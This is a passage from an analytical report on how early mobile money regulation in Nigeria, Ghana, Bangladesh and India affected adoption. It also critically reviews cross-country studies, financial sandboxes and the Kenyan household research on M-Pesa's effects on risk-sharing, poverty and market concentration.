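Nigeria's figure for 2023 is almost exactly Ghana's for 2018. The entry of phone companies does not explain the timing of Nigeria's growth well. Transactions more than tripled in 2019, when the first phone company subsidiaries had only provisional approval, and more than doubled again in 2020. Several of the best-known apps, including OPay and PalmPay, belong to financial technology companies, which the ban had never kept out.

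The largest jump, more than fivefold, came in 2023. FinDev Gateway's *Pocket Banks* (2026) attributes it to a cash shortage that the central bank caused. In late 2022 the bank began withdrawing old banknotes, but the new ones arrived slowly, and currency in circulation fell from 3.29 trillion naira in December to 1.38 trillion at the end of January. Market traders and drivers who had always used cash had to find another way to get paid. Many of them evidently kept using mobile money, because transactions per adult rose by another 56% in 2024.

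Evans and Pirchio (2015), in *An Empirical Examination of Why Mobile Money Schemes Ignite*, listed Nigeria among the failures and concluded that schemes take off quickly or not at all. Mobile money's growth in Nigeria more than a decade after the first rules is evidence that schemes can still take off after a slow start.

Counts of users are less clear. FinDev Gateway reports that mobile money users rose from 5.2 million in 2020 to 12.8 million in 2023, and that use of non-bank services "like mobile money apps" rose from 32% to 57% of adults. The second figure must cover much more than mobile money, since 12.8 million people would be only about 15% of Nigeria's adult population in 2010, and the population has grown since. The IMF reports 495 registered accounts per 1,000 adults by 2024, but one person can hold several. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that financial inclusion, the broader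 goal, had reached 74% in June 2025 by the central bank's own figure, against a target of 95% for the end of 2024.

The main obstacle to mobile money in Nigeria in the first decade was probably the ban on phone companies running it. The framework's early date contributed indirectly, because the central bank decided who could enter the market before it had seen anyone try to run a service. But an equally early framework that allowed phone companies would have let them start. Lifting the ban was not enough to bring mass use, and the growth that did come was due in good part to the cash shortage.

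### Ghana: several banks in every service

The Bank of Ghana wanted its 2008 rules to let every bank and every phone company serve the others' customers from the start. Only banks could issue electronic money, usually with a phone company as partner, and the rules banned exclusive partnerships. Ezechukwu reports that each service needed at least three banks. CGAP's *Ghana* quotes the central bank's argument that this would give "maximum connectivity and hence maximum outreach".

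The rule gave the banks little reason to invest. If one bank paid to advertise a service or train its agents, rival banks in the same partnership would share the benefit. According to CGAP's *Unintentional Consequences*, the phone companies instead built the platforms, recruited the agents and paid for marketing, while the customers and agents legally belonged to the banks. "We're building the industry but they'll own it," one manager complained. Each phone company had to persuade between three and ten partner banks before it could change a product. It also had to approach the Bank of Ghana through those banks. As a result, a rule meant to keep mobile money under supervision left the regulator with little direct contact with the companies running the market and widened the information gap between them.

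Many people registered for mobile money, but few used it. *Regulating on the Frontier* (Sawyer and Welch 2018), a teaching case from the Fletcher School at Tufts University, reports that in 2013 MTN, the largest phone company, had 3 million mobile money subscribers but only 1.5 million transactions a month, an average of one per subscriber every two months. At Tigo, a smaller rival, 13% of subscribers were active.

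In 2015 the Bank of Ghana replaced the rules with guidelines that created a licence for dedicated electronic money issuers, which phone companies could obtain through subsidiaries. Dias (2025), in *Regulatory Exemplars Country Report*, credits the change with "the ensuing flood of investments and growth". The share of adults with a mobile money account rose from 13% in 2014 to 39% in 2017 and 60% in 2021.

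### What else changed in Ghana

Growth had started before the reform, which those survey years don't show. IMF data show 22 active accounts per 1,000 adults in 2012 and 156 in 2014, a sevenfold rise under the old rules. Transactions per adult grew by a factor of 2.7 in 2014, 2.3 in 2015 and 2.0 in 2016, according to the IMF, so the growth rate was already falling when the new guidelines took effect. Percentage growth usually slows as a market gets bigger, and the absolute yearly gains were much larger after 2015. Still, the yearly figures don't show a turning point for Ghana in 2015.

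The reform might have helped mobile money grow before it was official. The Bank of Ghana had been consulting phone companies since 2011 and published a supportive strategy in August 2014. A company that expected to own its customer relationships soon had good reason to start investing. Yearly totals for one country cannot separate this effect from the ordinary growth of a young network.

Besides admitting subsidiaries, the 2015 guidelines also set rules for agents and identity checks. The identity rules may have mattered a great deal, because in a 2010 survey cited by Sawyer and Welch, 90% of Ghanaian adults without a bank account could not meet the requirements for opening one.

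Later events add to the difficulty. In May 2018 a public company linked the rival mobile money services, letting customers send money between them. Dias writes that this "immediately triggered an exponential growth of mobile money", but these transfers had reached only 2.27 million by the end of the year. Even if that is a monthly count, it was under 2% of the average monthly total. The pandemic probably had more effect. In 2020 the central bank raised transaction limits and cut fees, and transactions rose by 41% between the second and third quarters.

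Mobile money can also start slowly under permissive rules. *Building Inclusive Payment Ecosystems* (Mattern and McKay, 2018) reports that only about 12% of Tanzanian adults had ever used mobile money by 2010, two years after launch. Vodacom's service grew after Rene Meza took over in 2011 and spent heavily on agents. Within five years of launch, a household survey had found a user in 35% of Tanzanian households, whereas only 13% of Ghanaian adults had an account five years after MTN's launch. The household measure tends to give a higher figure, since a household counts if any member is a user, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Ghana's rules did some harm.

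The Bank of Ghana's 2008 rules did harm because they put banks in charge and required several partners. CGAP concludes more broadly that policymakers may be better off not setting rules in advance for a young industry, because they cannot predict who will want to build it. That is a good argument against choosing the entrant in advance, but a weaker one against early rules in general. The Bank of Ghana could have set standards in 2008 for any company willing to meet them, without having to predict whether banks would want to build the industry.

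CGAP is not a neutral judge of this reform, because it approached the Bank of Ghana in 2011 to suggest a review, ran much of the consultation, and later published Mattern and McKay's favourable account of the result. The Gates Foundation funded Dias's study and Evans and Pirchio's, and had given Vodacom $4.8 million towards its expansion in Tanzania. The incentives that CGAP describes are believable, and both banks and phone companies confirmed them to Sawyer and Welch, but its claims about how much the reform achieved deserve more caution.

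### Bangladesh: growth with a bank in charge

Mobile money can succeed under rules that require a bank to lead. bKash opened in Bangladesh in 2011 under such rules, as a subsidiary of BRAC Bank, and grew very quickly. Bangladesh was the only one of the eight countries in Evans and Pirchio's top group that required a bank to do more than hold the funds.

Ezechukwu's explanation is that bKash had the support of the phone companies that served most of the country's subscribers. Those companies supplied the network but did not own the service. Another difference from Ghana is that bKash was the subsidiary of a single bank and had no other business to distract it. Its spending on agents and advertising would bring customers to bKash itself. No bank in Ghana could count on that, and licensed companies in Nigeria often had no money to spend.

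A rule against phone companies may therefore do little damage if a permitted company has the money and motive to build a network. Bangladesh had such a company, and neither the date nor the strictness of the country's rule stopped it. In Pakistan, the phone company Telenor reached a similar position by buying 51% of a bank. But a regulator that writes the rule first cannot know whether such a company will come forward.

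### India: small wallets and a public network

The Reserve Bank of India was even stricter about requiring banks. Its 2008 rules let only licensed banks offer mobile banking payments, and only to people who already had an account or a card with them. Only 35% of Indian adults had a bank account in 2011, according to figures that Evans and Pirchio collected, so the rule excluded most of the people whom mobile money reached elsewhere. Other companies could issue prepaid wallets, but customers could not withdraw cash from them, so a wallet was useless for sending money to a relative in a village without card machines.

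K.C. Chakrabarty, the Reserve Bank's deputy governor, defended this in 2012, arguing that only banks could provide the savings and credit that poor households needed alongside payments. Two years later the Reserve Bank let phone companies and supermarket chains apply to open payments banks, the model that Nigeria seems to have followed. It gave provisional approval to 11 in 2015, but only four were operating by 2018. Ezechukwu blames the strict conditions. Payments banks could not lend, could hold no more than 100,000 rupees (about $1,600) per customer, and had to offer attractive interest to compete with ordinary banks. As a group they lost money in both 2016–17 and 2017–18.

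Phone payments in India reached mass use through bank accounts instead of mobile money. In 2016 the National Payments Corporation of India, a company that the Reserve Bank and the commercial banks had set up, launched the Unified Payments Interface (UPI). UPI moves money instantly between bank accounts, and customers can use it through any participating app, including those from companies that are not banks. It passed 10 billion payments a month in August 2023. By then a government campaign that began in 2014 had opened hundreds of millions of basic bank accounts, so many people had an account they could use with UPI.

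Chakrabarty's reliance on banks looks much better after UPI than it did in 2015, but it depended on a national campaign to open accounts and a public network that let technology companies deal with customers. A public network alone was not enough in Ghana, where the instant-payment system for banks opened in August 2015 and handled 184 transactions in all of 2016, according to Dias. Use grew only after August 2018, when the operator linked the system to mobile money, and reached 37.7 million transactions in 2021. In India, people who lacked accounts before 2014 still waited years for digital payments because of the Reserve Bank's restrictions, but the country did not lose them permanently.

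### Did the restrictions protect depositors?

Defenders of these regulators can reply that Kenya's approach was a gamble that happened to succeed. Its central bank let millions of people entrust money to a company that it may not have had the legal power to regulate. If Safaricom's records had been false, people would now routinely cite Kenya as a warning against test-and-learn. Nigeria's caution is also easier to understand given that its central bank had to rescue several banks in the year it published the framework.

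But that crisis came from bank lending. Nigeria's framework already required full backing for prepaid balances, and this protection did not depend on whether a phone company or a payment processor ran the service. In Ghana, banks held the pooled cash under the old rules too. Keeping phone companies from leading the services therefore added little protection against bad loans. It could have reduced the risk of false records or fraud by a phone company's staff, but only if the banks checked their partners carefully. CGAP found that Ghana's banks had declined nearly every active role that the rules gave them.

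Ghana's later experience is close to a test of the argument that Kenya was lucky. Customers' balances had reached about 7 billion cedis by 2020, mostly with phone companies' subsidiaries. Dias interviewed a range of people in the market up to late 2023 and reports complaints about outages, fees and unfair competition, but no loss of customers' funds. This makes Kenya's safe result look less like luck, but the evidence is weak because the study was about competition and rare disasters may not have happened yet.

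The Nigerian official's fear of dominance is better supported. MTN had over 70% of Ghana's mobile money accounts in 2023, and because so many other companies relied on its system, its outages disrupted the whole market. Safaricom reached a similar position in Kenya. A central bank can respond to dominance without a ban. Obaigbona's slides include a duty on phone companies to open their networks to every payment service on equal terms, which directly addresses the worry that rivals would lose access.

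Restriction also left people exposed to the risks of cash. Nigeria's central bank had kept phone companies out of mobile money for the sake of stability. When its banknote policy caused a cash shortage in early 2023, Nigerians with a working payment app could still buy food and get paid, while many others queued outside banks.

### Undoing an early rule

The law made it easy for the Bank of Ghana to correct its mistake. Sawyer and Welch write that the bank could change payment rules without asking Parliament or the president. The correction still took seven years, from 2008 to 2015, about as long as Kenya took to write its first detailed regulations.

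Much of the delay came from within the Bank of Ghana. Officials went to Kenya to study M-Pesa and came back in favour of admitting non-banks, but senior decision-makers still thought that banks should be integral to mobile money. The banking department led the reform but had no power to supervise the new companies, and nobody had decided which department would supervise them. The banks, which had shown little interest in mobile money, also did not want to be bypassed. After 2015 they imposed unfavourable terms on the new issuers' bank accounts and lobbied for stricter rules. The central bank gained full legal power to license the issuers only in 2019.

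Nigeria's ban lasted nine years. Obaigbona had said it would be temporary, lasting only until the two regulators resolved their differences, but he gave them no deadline. The central bank spent three of those years on super-agents and shared agent networks, which let it respond to poor results without lifting the ban.

A restrictive rule also makes its own failure hard to detect. Low use under the rule can look like low demand, and the companies that might prove otherwise are not in the market. Ghana's officials found their best evidence in Kenya. If every central bank had restricted phone companies in 2008, none of them would have had such an example to study.

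When Ghana corrected its rules in 2015, nobody had to close an account, and the phone companies kept using the systems they had already built. The Bank of Ghana had a harder time imposing a new restriction in 2019. The Payment Systems and Services Act required Ghanaians to own at least 30% of a payment company, and MTN's mobile money business did not comply. By then it was too large to shut down without hurting customers and disrupting the market, so the central bank gave it a special dispensation in exchange for more capital and limits on some of its prices.

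## Statistical comparisons of countries and firms

Comparing many countries might isolate the effect of regulation, which no single country's history can do. If heavy rules hold mobile money back, they should do so repeatedly in countries that differ in other ways. In the best-known comparison, Evans and Pirchio studied 22 developing countries and concluded that heavy regulation is "generally fatal" to a new service.

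### How Evans and Pirchio sorted the countries

After a preliminary look at the evidence, they picked countries to get roughly equal numbers of successes and failures. They gathered whatever figures they could find for each country on registered users, active users, transactions and agents. To date ignition, they plotted a country's growth and looked for the point where the curve turned sharply upward. In most cases they had to use counts of registered users, which they call a poor substitute for data on actual use.

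They judged that mobile money had grown explosively in eight countries, weakly in three and hardly at all in eight. They did not classify the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Sri Lanka, where services were too new, or Paraguay, for which they lacked data.

| | Explosive growth | Weak growth | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Bangladesh, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Rwanda, Somaliland, Tanzania, Uganda, Zimbabwe | Ghana, Pakistan, Philippines | Burkina Faso, Haiti, India, Indonesia, Madagascar, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa |
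| Median income per person, 2013 | $1,007 | $1,871 | $2,296 |
| Median agents per 10,000 adults | 27.6 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Median time to ignition | 17 months | 16 months | None after a median of 63 months |

Evans and Pirchio name Tanzania as the slowest of the explosive group, at 36 to 48 months. But they put Côte d'Ivoire at 45 months, and one of their tables gives Tanzania a narrower range of 36 to 42, so Côte d'Ivoire may have been slower. They draw no causal conclusion from the figures on agents. The numbers of agents and customers have to grow together, because shopkeepers will not become agents without customers to serve and customers will not join without agents nearby.

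For regulation, Evans and Pirchio looked at who could run a service, how strictly it had to check customers' identities and who could act as an agent. They then gave each country a short label, such as "minimal restrictions" or "heavy restrictions" on phone companies. If minimal or no restrictions count as light rules, and moderately heavy or heavy restrictions count as heavy ones, the clear successes and failures divide like this:

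| | Explosive growth | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 7 | 1 (Burkina Faso) |
| Heavy rules | 1 (Bangladesh) | 7 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if regulation made no difference. There are 12,870 ways to choose which eight of the 16 countries have light rules. In 64 of them, exactly seven of the chosen countries are successes, and in one, all eight are. Another 65 are at least as lopsided in the opposite direction. The probability is therefore 130 out of 12,870, or about 1%.

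The result depends little on how the three weak cases are classified. The probability is about 0.005 if they count as failures and 0.02 if they count as successes. Evans and Pirchio write that researchers rarely find such a stark difference. But the calculation assumes that the labels are correct and that each country is independent evidence, and both assumptions have problems.

### Why the result is weaker than it looks

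Some of the labels are debatable. Uganda and Madagascar both required a phone company to have a partner bank, though in Madagascar the partnership had to be exclusive. Evans and Pirchio called Uganda's restrictions minimal and Madagascar's moderately heavy. They also judged that mobile money had succeeded in Uganda and failed in Madagascar. Because they had chosen the countries partly by outcome, they knew which had succeeded when they assessed the rules. Moving Madagascar to the light row raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.04. Indonesia is also borderline, because non-banks could get a licence to issue electronic money but the rules on agents and identity checks were strict. Moving Indonesia as well raises the probability to 0.12, which most researchers would not call significant.

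The outcomes are also partly a matter of judgement. In Burkina Faso, one service had 60,000 registered users after two years, and Evans and Pirchio found no figures for the other. They reasoned that companies tend to publicise good news, so silence probably meant failure. That is a sensible guess, but Burkina Faso is one of only 16 countries in the table. It also had the same electronic money rules as Côte d'Ivoire, because the two share a central bank, yet mobile money took off in Côte d'Ivoire.

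Evans and Pirchio also assessed countries after different lengths of time. They classed Mexico and Nigeria as failures when the countries' first services were 36 and 47 months old, respectively. Côte d'Ivoire took 45 months to ignite, so they might well have called it a failure too if they had assessed it at 36 months.

Choosing countries by outcome could exaggerate a link between regulation and success if the best-documented countries were the ones people already cited as lessons about regulation, but it would not create a link by itself. Choosing them this way also means that the table cannot show how often light rules lead to success. Suppose the eight successes were the only ones anywhere and the eight failures represented 40. Countries with light rules would then have had seven successes and five failures, and those with heavy rules one success and 35 failures. Heavy rules would still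 look far worse, but the success rate under light rules would be 58%, not the 88% calculated from the raw table.

Poverty is a more serious complication, because it predicts the outcomes almost as well as regulation does. Income figures are available for 15 of the 16 countries. Dividing them at $1,400 per person classifies 12 correctly, with every explosive case below the line and five of the failures above it. Classifying by light or heavy rules gets 13 right. Hindsight makes it easy to find a good dividing line, but it may have influenced the regulatory labels too.

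Evans and Pirchio acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations. People in very poor countries have worse ways to send money, so they have more reason to adopt a new one. Their governments may also regulate lightly because they have few banks to rely on and little to lose. One rough check is to look only at the 11 countries with incomes below $1,600. Six of the seven successes in this group had light rules, and three of the four failures had heavy ones. The pattern remains, but the probability of getting it by chance rises to about 0.09.

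The countries were not independent trials either. Tanzania's officials copied Kenya's approach, and Evans and Pirchio suspect that successful methods spread through the region in the same way. Airtel also ran services in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, and MTN in Côte d'Ivoire, Rwanda and Uganda. If a company's experience recruiting agents in one country helped it in the next, some of the later successes were partly due to earlier ones.

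The table is still fair evidence that barring phone companies tends to hold mobile money back, and it suggests that the damage from entry rules in Ghana and Nigeria was not an isolated problem. But "generally fatal" is too strong, given Bangladesh's success and Nigeria's later growth.

### Strictness and entry, but not timing

Evans and Pirchio did not record whether a country's rules came before or after its first mobile money service, so their study would offer little evidence about when to regulate even if every label were right. They did note whether each country had specific mobile money rules by the time of the study. Six of the eight countries labeled explosive had them, and so did six of the eight labeled failures. For Kenya, they used electronic money regulations dated 2013, six years after M-Pesa launched.

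Where dates are given for both the rules and the first service, three of the eight failures appear to have regulated after launch, and strictly, which a defender of waiting would not expect. India's first service dates from 2007 and its guidelines from 2008. Indonesia's dates are 2007 and 2009, and South Africa's are 2004 and 2006. But these dates may mislead, since South Africa's 2006 paper revised earlier ones. Nigeria clearly wrote its rules first. The list is too patchy to support a test of timing in either direction.

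"Light" also covers different arrangements. Somaliland required no licence and had almost no enforcement, while Tanzania attached detailed conditions to its letters. Evans and Pirchio put both among the countries with few restrictions because both let phone companies into the market. They add that countries where mobile money took off generally required full bank backing for customers' balances, so their result does not show that governments can do without safeguards for customers' money.

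Sri Lanka offers a comparison within one country. Its first services, from 2007, followed a bank-centred model and never gained wide use. In 2011 the central bank allowed non-banks to operate, subject to capital requirements. Dialog, the largest phone company, launched in June 2012 and signed up a million subscribers in a year, about a fifth of them active. One year after that launch, the country had 11.4 agents per 10,000 adults, compared with 2.7 in Kenya at the same stage. Geography and much else stayed the same before and after the reform, although by 2012 Dialog could also learn from five years of M-Pesa. The reform changed who could enter the market, so the comparison does not show whether the central bank should have waited before writing rules in 2007.

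### Later studies with larger samples

Later researchers replaced labels with numerical indices and used surveys of individuals. In *What Regulatory Frameworks Are More Conducive to Mobile Banking?* (Gutierrez and Singh 2013), a World Bank paper with a grant from the Korean government, the index runs from 0 to 6. A country could earn up to a point for each of the following:

- legal recognition of electronic signatures
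- consumer protection
- customers' ability to switch providers and use linked systems
- simpler identity checks for small or low-risk accounts
- permission for banks to use agents
- permission for non-banks to issue electronic money.

Gutierrez and Singh scored the laws of 35 countries on six features, as the laws stood at the end of 2010, and matched the scores to a 2011 survey of about 37,000 people. After adjusting for income, education, region and other differences, each extra point on the score was associated with a 3.1 percentage point increase in the probability that a person used a phone to send or receive money or pay bills. Among people without bank accounts, the increase was 1.6 percentage points. When they entered the six features separately, allowing non-banks to issue electronic money was associated with an increase of 2.7 percentage points.

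The two pairs of researchers rate many of the same countries in almost opposite ways, so this result supports Evans and Pirchio less than it seems to. Mexico, one of Evans and Pirchio's failures, has the highest score of all 35. Indonesia ties with Kenya, while Bangladesh scores only 1. The five explosive countries in the index average 3.1, and the six failures average 4.4.

Part of the explanation is that Gutierrez and Singh give credit for supportive laws, while Evans and Pirchio credit the absence of restrictions. A country with a good electronic signatures act and generous consumer protection can score well on the first measure even if it keeps phone companies out. The survey also counts bank customers who use their phones to reach an ordinary account, which is a different business from mobile money. Citing both papers as evidence that "good regulation" helps combines two incompatible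 definitions of "good".

The sample of 37,000 people also provides less evidence about regulation than its size suggests, because everyone in a country shares the same regulatory score. The comparison between rules therefore rests on 35 countries, and the researchers adjust for seven other national characteristics as well as region. They say they have not established causation. Countries may write supportive laws because mobile money has already grown, as happened in Kenya and Tanzania. The researchers tried to address this problem statistically by using a general measure of legal rights, but this approach failed a standard test.

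Gutierrez and Singh also compare groups within each country, which is more careful because it removes anything that affects everyone there equally. They checked whether people without bank accounts lagged less behind other people in using mobile money where non-banks could issue electronic money. For sending money, the gap was 0.8 percentage points smaller, but the evidence was weak. For receiving money, they found no clear difference. They also found a correlation between stronger consumer protection and lower use among the poorest fifth of the population. They call this puzzling and suggest that protection may raise the cost of the service. If so, strict rules on conduct could exclude some of the people they are supposed to help, but this explanation is only a guess.

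Lashitew, van Tulder and Liasse (2019), in *Mobile phones for financial inclusion*, combined a comparison of a larger set of countries with a case study of M-Pesa. They measured regulation by the quality of the telecoms regulator, meaning its transparency, independence, resources and power to enforce. They had no measure of the mobile money rules themselves. They used one set of national figures, mostly averages for 2010 to 2014, and did not follow countries through changes in their rules.

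Across 102 countries, those with better telecoms regulators tended to have more mobile money accounts. An increase of 0.17 on the index, about one standard deviation, was associated with a rise of roughly 1.2 percentage points in the share of adults with an account. That is large compared with the average of 3.3%, which includes countries with no service. But Lashitew and colleagues found no significant link between regulators and the share of people who sent or received money by phone. Asongu, Biekpe and Cassimon (2020), in *On the diffusion of mobile phone innovations for financial inclusion*, re-ran the analysis with fewer overlapping variables in each version. They say this confirmed the original findings, but the link between regulators and accounts was statistically significant in only one of their four versions.

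If the link is real, it fits the argument that test-and-learn needs a competent supervisor, because an independent telecoms regulator with staff and enforcement powers is nearly the opposite of an absent one. In their case study, Lashitew and colleagues emphasise both Safaricom's leading role and supportive regulation, so they do not credit M-Pesa's success to the central bank alone.

The most detailed index comes from GSMA, the mobile operators' association. From 2013 GSMA classified countries by whether their rules were "enabling", and in 2018 it introduced graded scores. *The Mobile Money Regulatory Index* (Bahia and Muthiora, 2019) was the first full report and scored more than 80 countries on six dimensions. The index had 28 indicators until 2021, according to GSMA's *Evolution of the Mobile Money Regulatory Index*, and a later revision also took account of how rules operate in practice.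 That partly answers Aron's objection that such indices describe only the written law.

The index scores each country's rules but does not estimate their effect. GSMA has compared the scores with survey answers from almost 50,000 people in 46 countries. Digital Watch, a technology policy site, reports that mobile money use was higher where rules were more enabling, particularly among women, but does not give the size of the difference. *Introducing the Mobile Money Regulatory Index* (Muthiora, 2018) cites an earlier study by GSMA and Harvard Business School that also found enabling regulation to be an important predictor of success.

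GSMA's members benefit from permissive entry rules, and GSMA decides what counts as enabling. Its scoring covers areas such as taxation and market pricing, where operators have a stake in government policy. The scores are therefore closer to an industry's informed opinion than to a neutral measurement, though that doesn't make them wrong. GSMA accepts that an approach that works in one country often does not suit another. The scores also start too late to test the value of waiting, because Kenya and Tanzania had both passed their full laws by 2018.

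All of these studies treat wider use as success, but it may not be the best measure of benefit. *Innovations in emerging markets* (2019) reports that telecoms groups were more likely than banks to launch mobile money where legal rights were weaker and credit information was scarcer. It also reports that the broader economic benefits were larger when people got mobile money through a bank. Banks may have used the service to offer loans and savings as well as transfers, or they may have launched in economies that could make better use of it. Either way, a bank-led service with fewer users is not necessarily worse for the country.

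A proper test of timing would need at least the date each country's first service opened, the date its first general rules took effect, and separate measures of strictness and entry. Researchers could then compare countries that admitted the same kinds of company under similar safeguards but wrote their general rules at different times. They might not find enough such countries, because governments that wrote rules early often also restricted entry.

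### Firms in financial sandboxes

Many regulators have since formalised test-and-learn as the regulatory sandbox, in which selected firms test products for a limited time under supervision and relaxed rules. In principle, sandboxes offer better evidence than national comparisons, because researchers can compare firms in the same country under the same general law.

Cornelli and co-authors took this approach to the United Kingdom's financial sandbox, examining how much funding firms raised after they entered. Funding matters because a young company that cannot raise money may close before anyone learns whether its product works. Survival is another common measure, and both are relatively easy to track and help show whether a sandbox helps new firms.

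It is harder to explain why a firm does better after entering a sandbox. The regulator picks the participants, and it may pick firms that would have attracted investors anyway. A fair comparison therefore needs firms that passed the same selection but entered later. Even then, investors might fund a firm because the sandbox reduced legal uncertainty, because the regulator had examined the firm, or because they took admission as an official endorsement. If they were responding to a perceived endorsement, the sandbox could move money from firms outside it to firms inside it without increasing innovation overall.

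*Implementing Regulatory Sandboxes for Digital Health Innovation in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Mkalama and Andanda, 2026) cites Brown's term for the worst version of this problem, "riskwashing", which means making a product or business model look acceptably safe, whether or not it is. Researchers cannot tell riskwashing from good supervision by a rise in funding, because investors would respond to the official approval in both cases.

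Neither funding nor survival measures how much harm a sandbox prevented. To measure that, researchers would have to compare customer losses, complaints and security failures at firms in the sandbox with those at similar firms outside it. A low survival rate might be a good sign if the regulator had stopped dangerous products early. Mkalama and Andanda give a medical example, likening the US drug regulator's emergency authorisations during the Covid-19 pandemic to a sandbox. The regulator authorised three vaccines this way, but also hydroxychloroquine, whose authorisation it later had to withdraw. If success were measured by the number of products authorised, hydroxychloroquine would have counted too.

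The effect on later rules is just as important for test-and-learn, and funding figures don't measure it either. A useful study would trace what the regulator learned from each test, which rules it changed as a result and whether the new rules worked better. Outsiders would often struggle to do this. Mkalama and Andanda, who reviewed the literature on African financial sandboxes and interviewed people in the field, warn that the process can become a private conversation between the regulator and the regulated firm. Consumers and rival firms may never see the evidence behind a decision. Zain made a similar complaint in Kenya.

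A sandbox also fails to reproduce Kenya's approach well, because Kenya's central bank could watch a real national market. A small test can reveal a software fault or a confusing fee, but not what happens when most of a country depends on one company. It may also be too short to show whether a payment network will work. By Evans and Pirchio's estimates, mobile money took more than a year to ignite in five of the eight countries where it grew explosively. A one-year test in any of those five would have ended while the service still looked disappointing.

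## Studies of households, competition and lending after permission

Household surveys in Kenya come closer than user counts to measuring whether mobile money helped people. They also give some idea of what people would have lost if the central bank had made M-Pesa wait for a payments law.

### Coping with shocks

Before M-Pesa, relatives in the city and the countryside found it expensive to help each other in bad times. In the survey used for *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (Jack and Suri, 2014), remittances travelled an average of 200 kilometres, a trip that cost about $5 by bus.

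Their model has three people who agree to help whoever has a bad month, with a fixed cost for each transfer. If the cost is high, they send money only after large losses, and sometimes only one person sends it. As the cost falls, they cover smaller losses and more of them take part.

To test this, Jack and Suri surveyed 3,000 households in September 2008, in 118 places that already had at least one M-Pesa agent. They reinterviewed 2,282 of the households in late 2009 and mid-2010. Between the first interview and the follow-up, the share of households with an M-Pesa user rose from 43% to 70%. At least half of the households reported a setback, such as illness, in the six months before each interview.

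A setback cut consumption per person by 7–10% in households without M-Pesa, while the fall in households with it was too small to distinguish from zero. After a setback, users were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive money from other people. The difference was clearest among the poorest three-fifths of households. Average consumption in 2008 was about 73,000 shillings ($975) per person per year, so a 7% fall lasting a full year would have amounted to about $68 per person.

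M-Pesa's early users were richer and better educated than other people, so they might have coped better even without it. Jack and Suri therefore followed the same households over time and allowed for the effect of education, wealth and similar characteristics on how well they coped. They also repeated the analysis using the number of agents nearby instead of M-Pesa use, since most households have no say in where agents open. An older survey showed that, before M-Pesa, households in places that later gained many agents had coped no better than others.

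These checks make the result fairly convincing, although almost a quarter of the households dropped out of the study. Suri and colleagues report that researchers have since found similar effects in Mozambique, Bangladesh, Tanzania and Uganda.

### The dispute over poverty

A later estimate became much more famous. In 2016, Suri and Jack reported in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of extreme poverty. They had gone back to the surveyed households outside Nairobi in 2014 and reached 1,608 of them. For each one, they counted how many agents had opened within a kilometre between 2008 and 2010, and then estimated this equation:

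consumption in 2014 = a + b × (new agents nearby) + household characteristics + location effect + error

Consumption is in logarithms, so b is roughly the percentage difference in consumption associated with one more agent. The location effect means they compared households in the same small administrative area. They estimated similar equations for poverty.

| Difference for each extra agent within 1 km | All households | Households headed by women |
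|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person in 2014 | +1.2% | +3.1% |
| Change in consumption per person, 2008–2014 | −0.3% (not significant) | +1.4% |
| Share living on less than $1.25 a day | −0.7 points | −1.5 points |
| Share living on less than $2 a day | −0.7 points | −1.4 points |

The average household gained 4.7 agents, so its chance of being in extreme poverty was about 3.3 percentage points lower than if it had gained none. Suri and Jack applied estimates of this kind to the whole country and calculated that 194,000 households had been lifted out of poverty. They describe this as 2% of Kenya's households, but it is almost 4% of the 5 million total they give, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

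The table's second row casts some doubt on the claim about poverty, because households that gained more agents did not, on the whole, increase their consumption faster. Those headed by women did, but those headed by men may have done slightly worse. Gubbins suggests in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* that some money may simply have moved from men's households to women's. This could still have done a lot of good, since most households headed by women in Kenya have a single parent, but the country's total gain would be smaller. The study might also understate the benefit, because Suri and Jack first measured consumption more than a year after M-Pesa launched.

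Gubbins adds that the sample was much more urban than Kenya as a whole. It left out Nairobi, the far north and places that had no agent in 2008, so scaling the result up to the whole country is risky.

In *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere object that the study had no control group. This is overstated, because households that gained few agents nearby served as the comparison, although they were not assigned at random. Bateman and colleagues also suspect that agents opened where people were already prosperous. Suri and Jack had checked for this and found that early agent growth was unrelated to most of the household characteristics they measured. Gubbins found one exception in their results: agents increased more where people already used banks.

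Suri and Jack estimate that mobile money led 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main work. In MIT News, Suri gives the example of a woman who used to grow vegetables and now takes them to market or opens a food cart. Bateman and colleagues object that almost 46% of small Kenyan firms close within a year. But Suri and Jack's study measured consumption about four years after the agents arrived, so households whose businesses had failed by then would have brought the average down.

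Their argument about displacement is harder to answer. A woman who opens a vegetable stall may take customers from a neighbour's stall. If the neighbour has fewer agents nearby, the study counts the first woman's gain and uses the neighbour's reduced income to represent households with less access to M-Pesa. The study would then overestimate M-Pesa's benefit.

Bateman and colleagues also object that much of Safaricom's profit goes to foreign shareholders. That matters for Kenya as a whole, but the study measured what households consumed after paying M-Pesa's fees. They suggest that the study may have been designed to please its funders, but their only evidence is the funding.

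Suri and Jack do not appear to have replied directly. A commentator in Business Daily, a Kenyan newspaper, defended their work as rigorous and peer reviewed, but that defence does not answer the point about displaced businesses.

The study of shocks is a better guide than the poverty study to the harm a delay would have done. If Kenya had waited for its payments law, families would have gone without a cheap way to help each other for about four to seven more years. The poverty study compares households with more and fewer agents nearby, so it cannot measure how much poorer Kenya would have been without M-Pesa.

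### Safaricom's hold on the market

Safaricom already dominated Kenya's phone market when it launched M-Pesa, and had 78% of it in 2010. Its share of mobile money became even larger, reaching almost 99% in 2019, according to Sommer, Nsengumuremyi and colleagues in *How to Make Mobile Money and Digital Financial Services Work for Consumers*. By 2024 that share had fallen to 92.3%, with Airtel at 7.6% and a third service at 0.1%.

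M-Pesa's agents were one source of this strength. It had about 28,000 by April 2011, when Kenya had only about 1,000 bank branches. Safaricom did not let them work for other mobile money services, so a competitor had to find and train its own shopkeepers. In 2014 the Competition Authority of Kenya ended this exclusivity through a settlement with Safaricom. *Digital credit providers, regulatory frameworks, and structural power*, by Upadhyaya, Weitzberg and Bonyo, cites research showing that Safaricom responded in ways that helped customers who made small transfers. But Safaricom's market share five years later shows that sharing agents was not enough for rivals to catch up.

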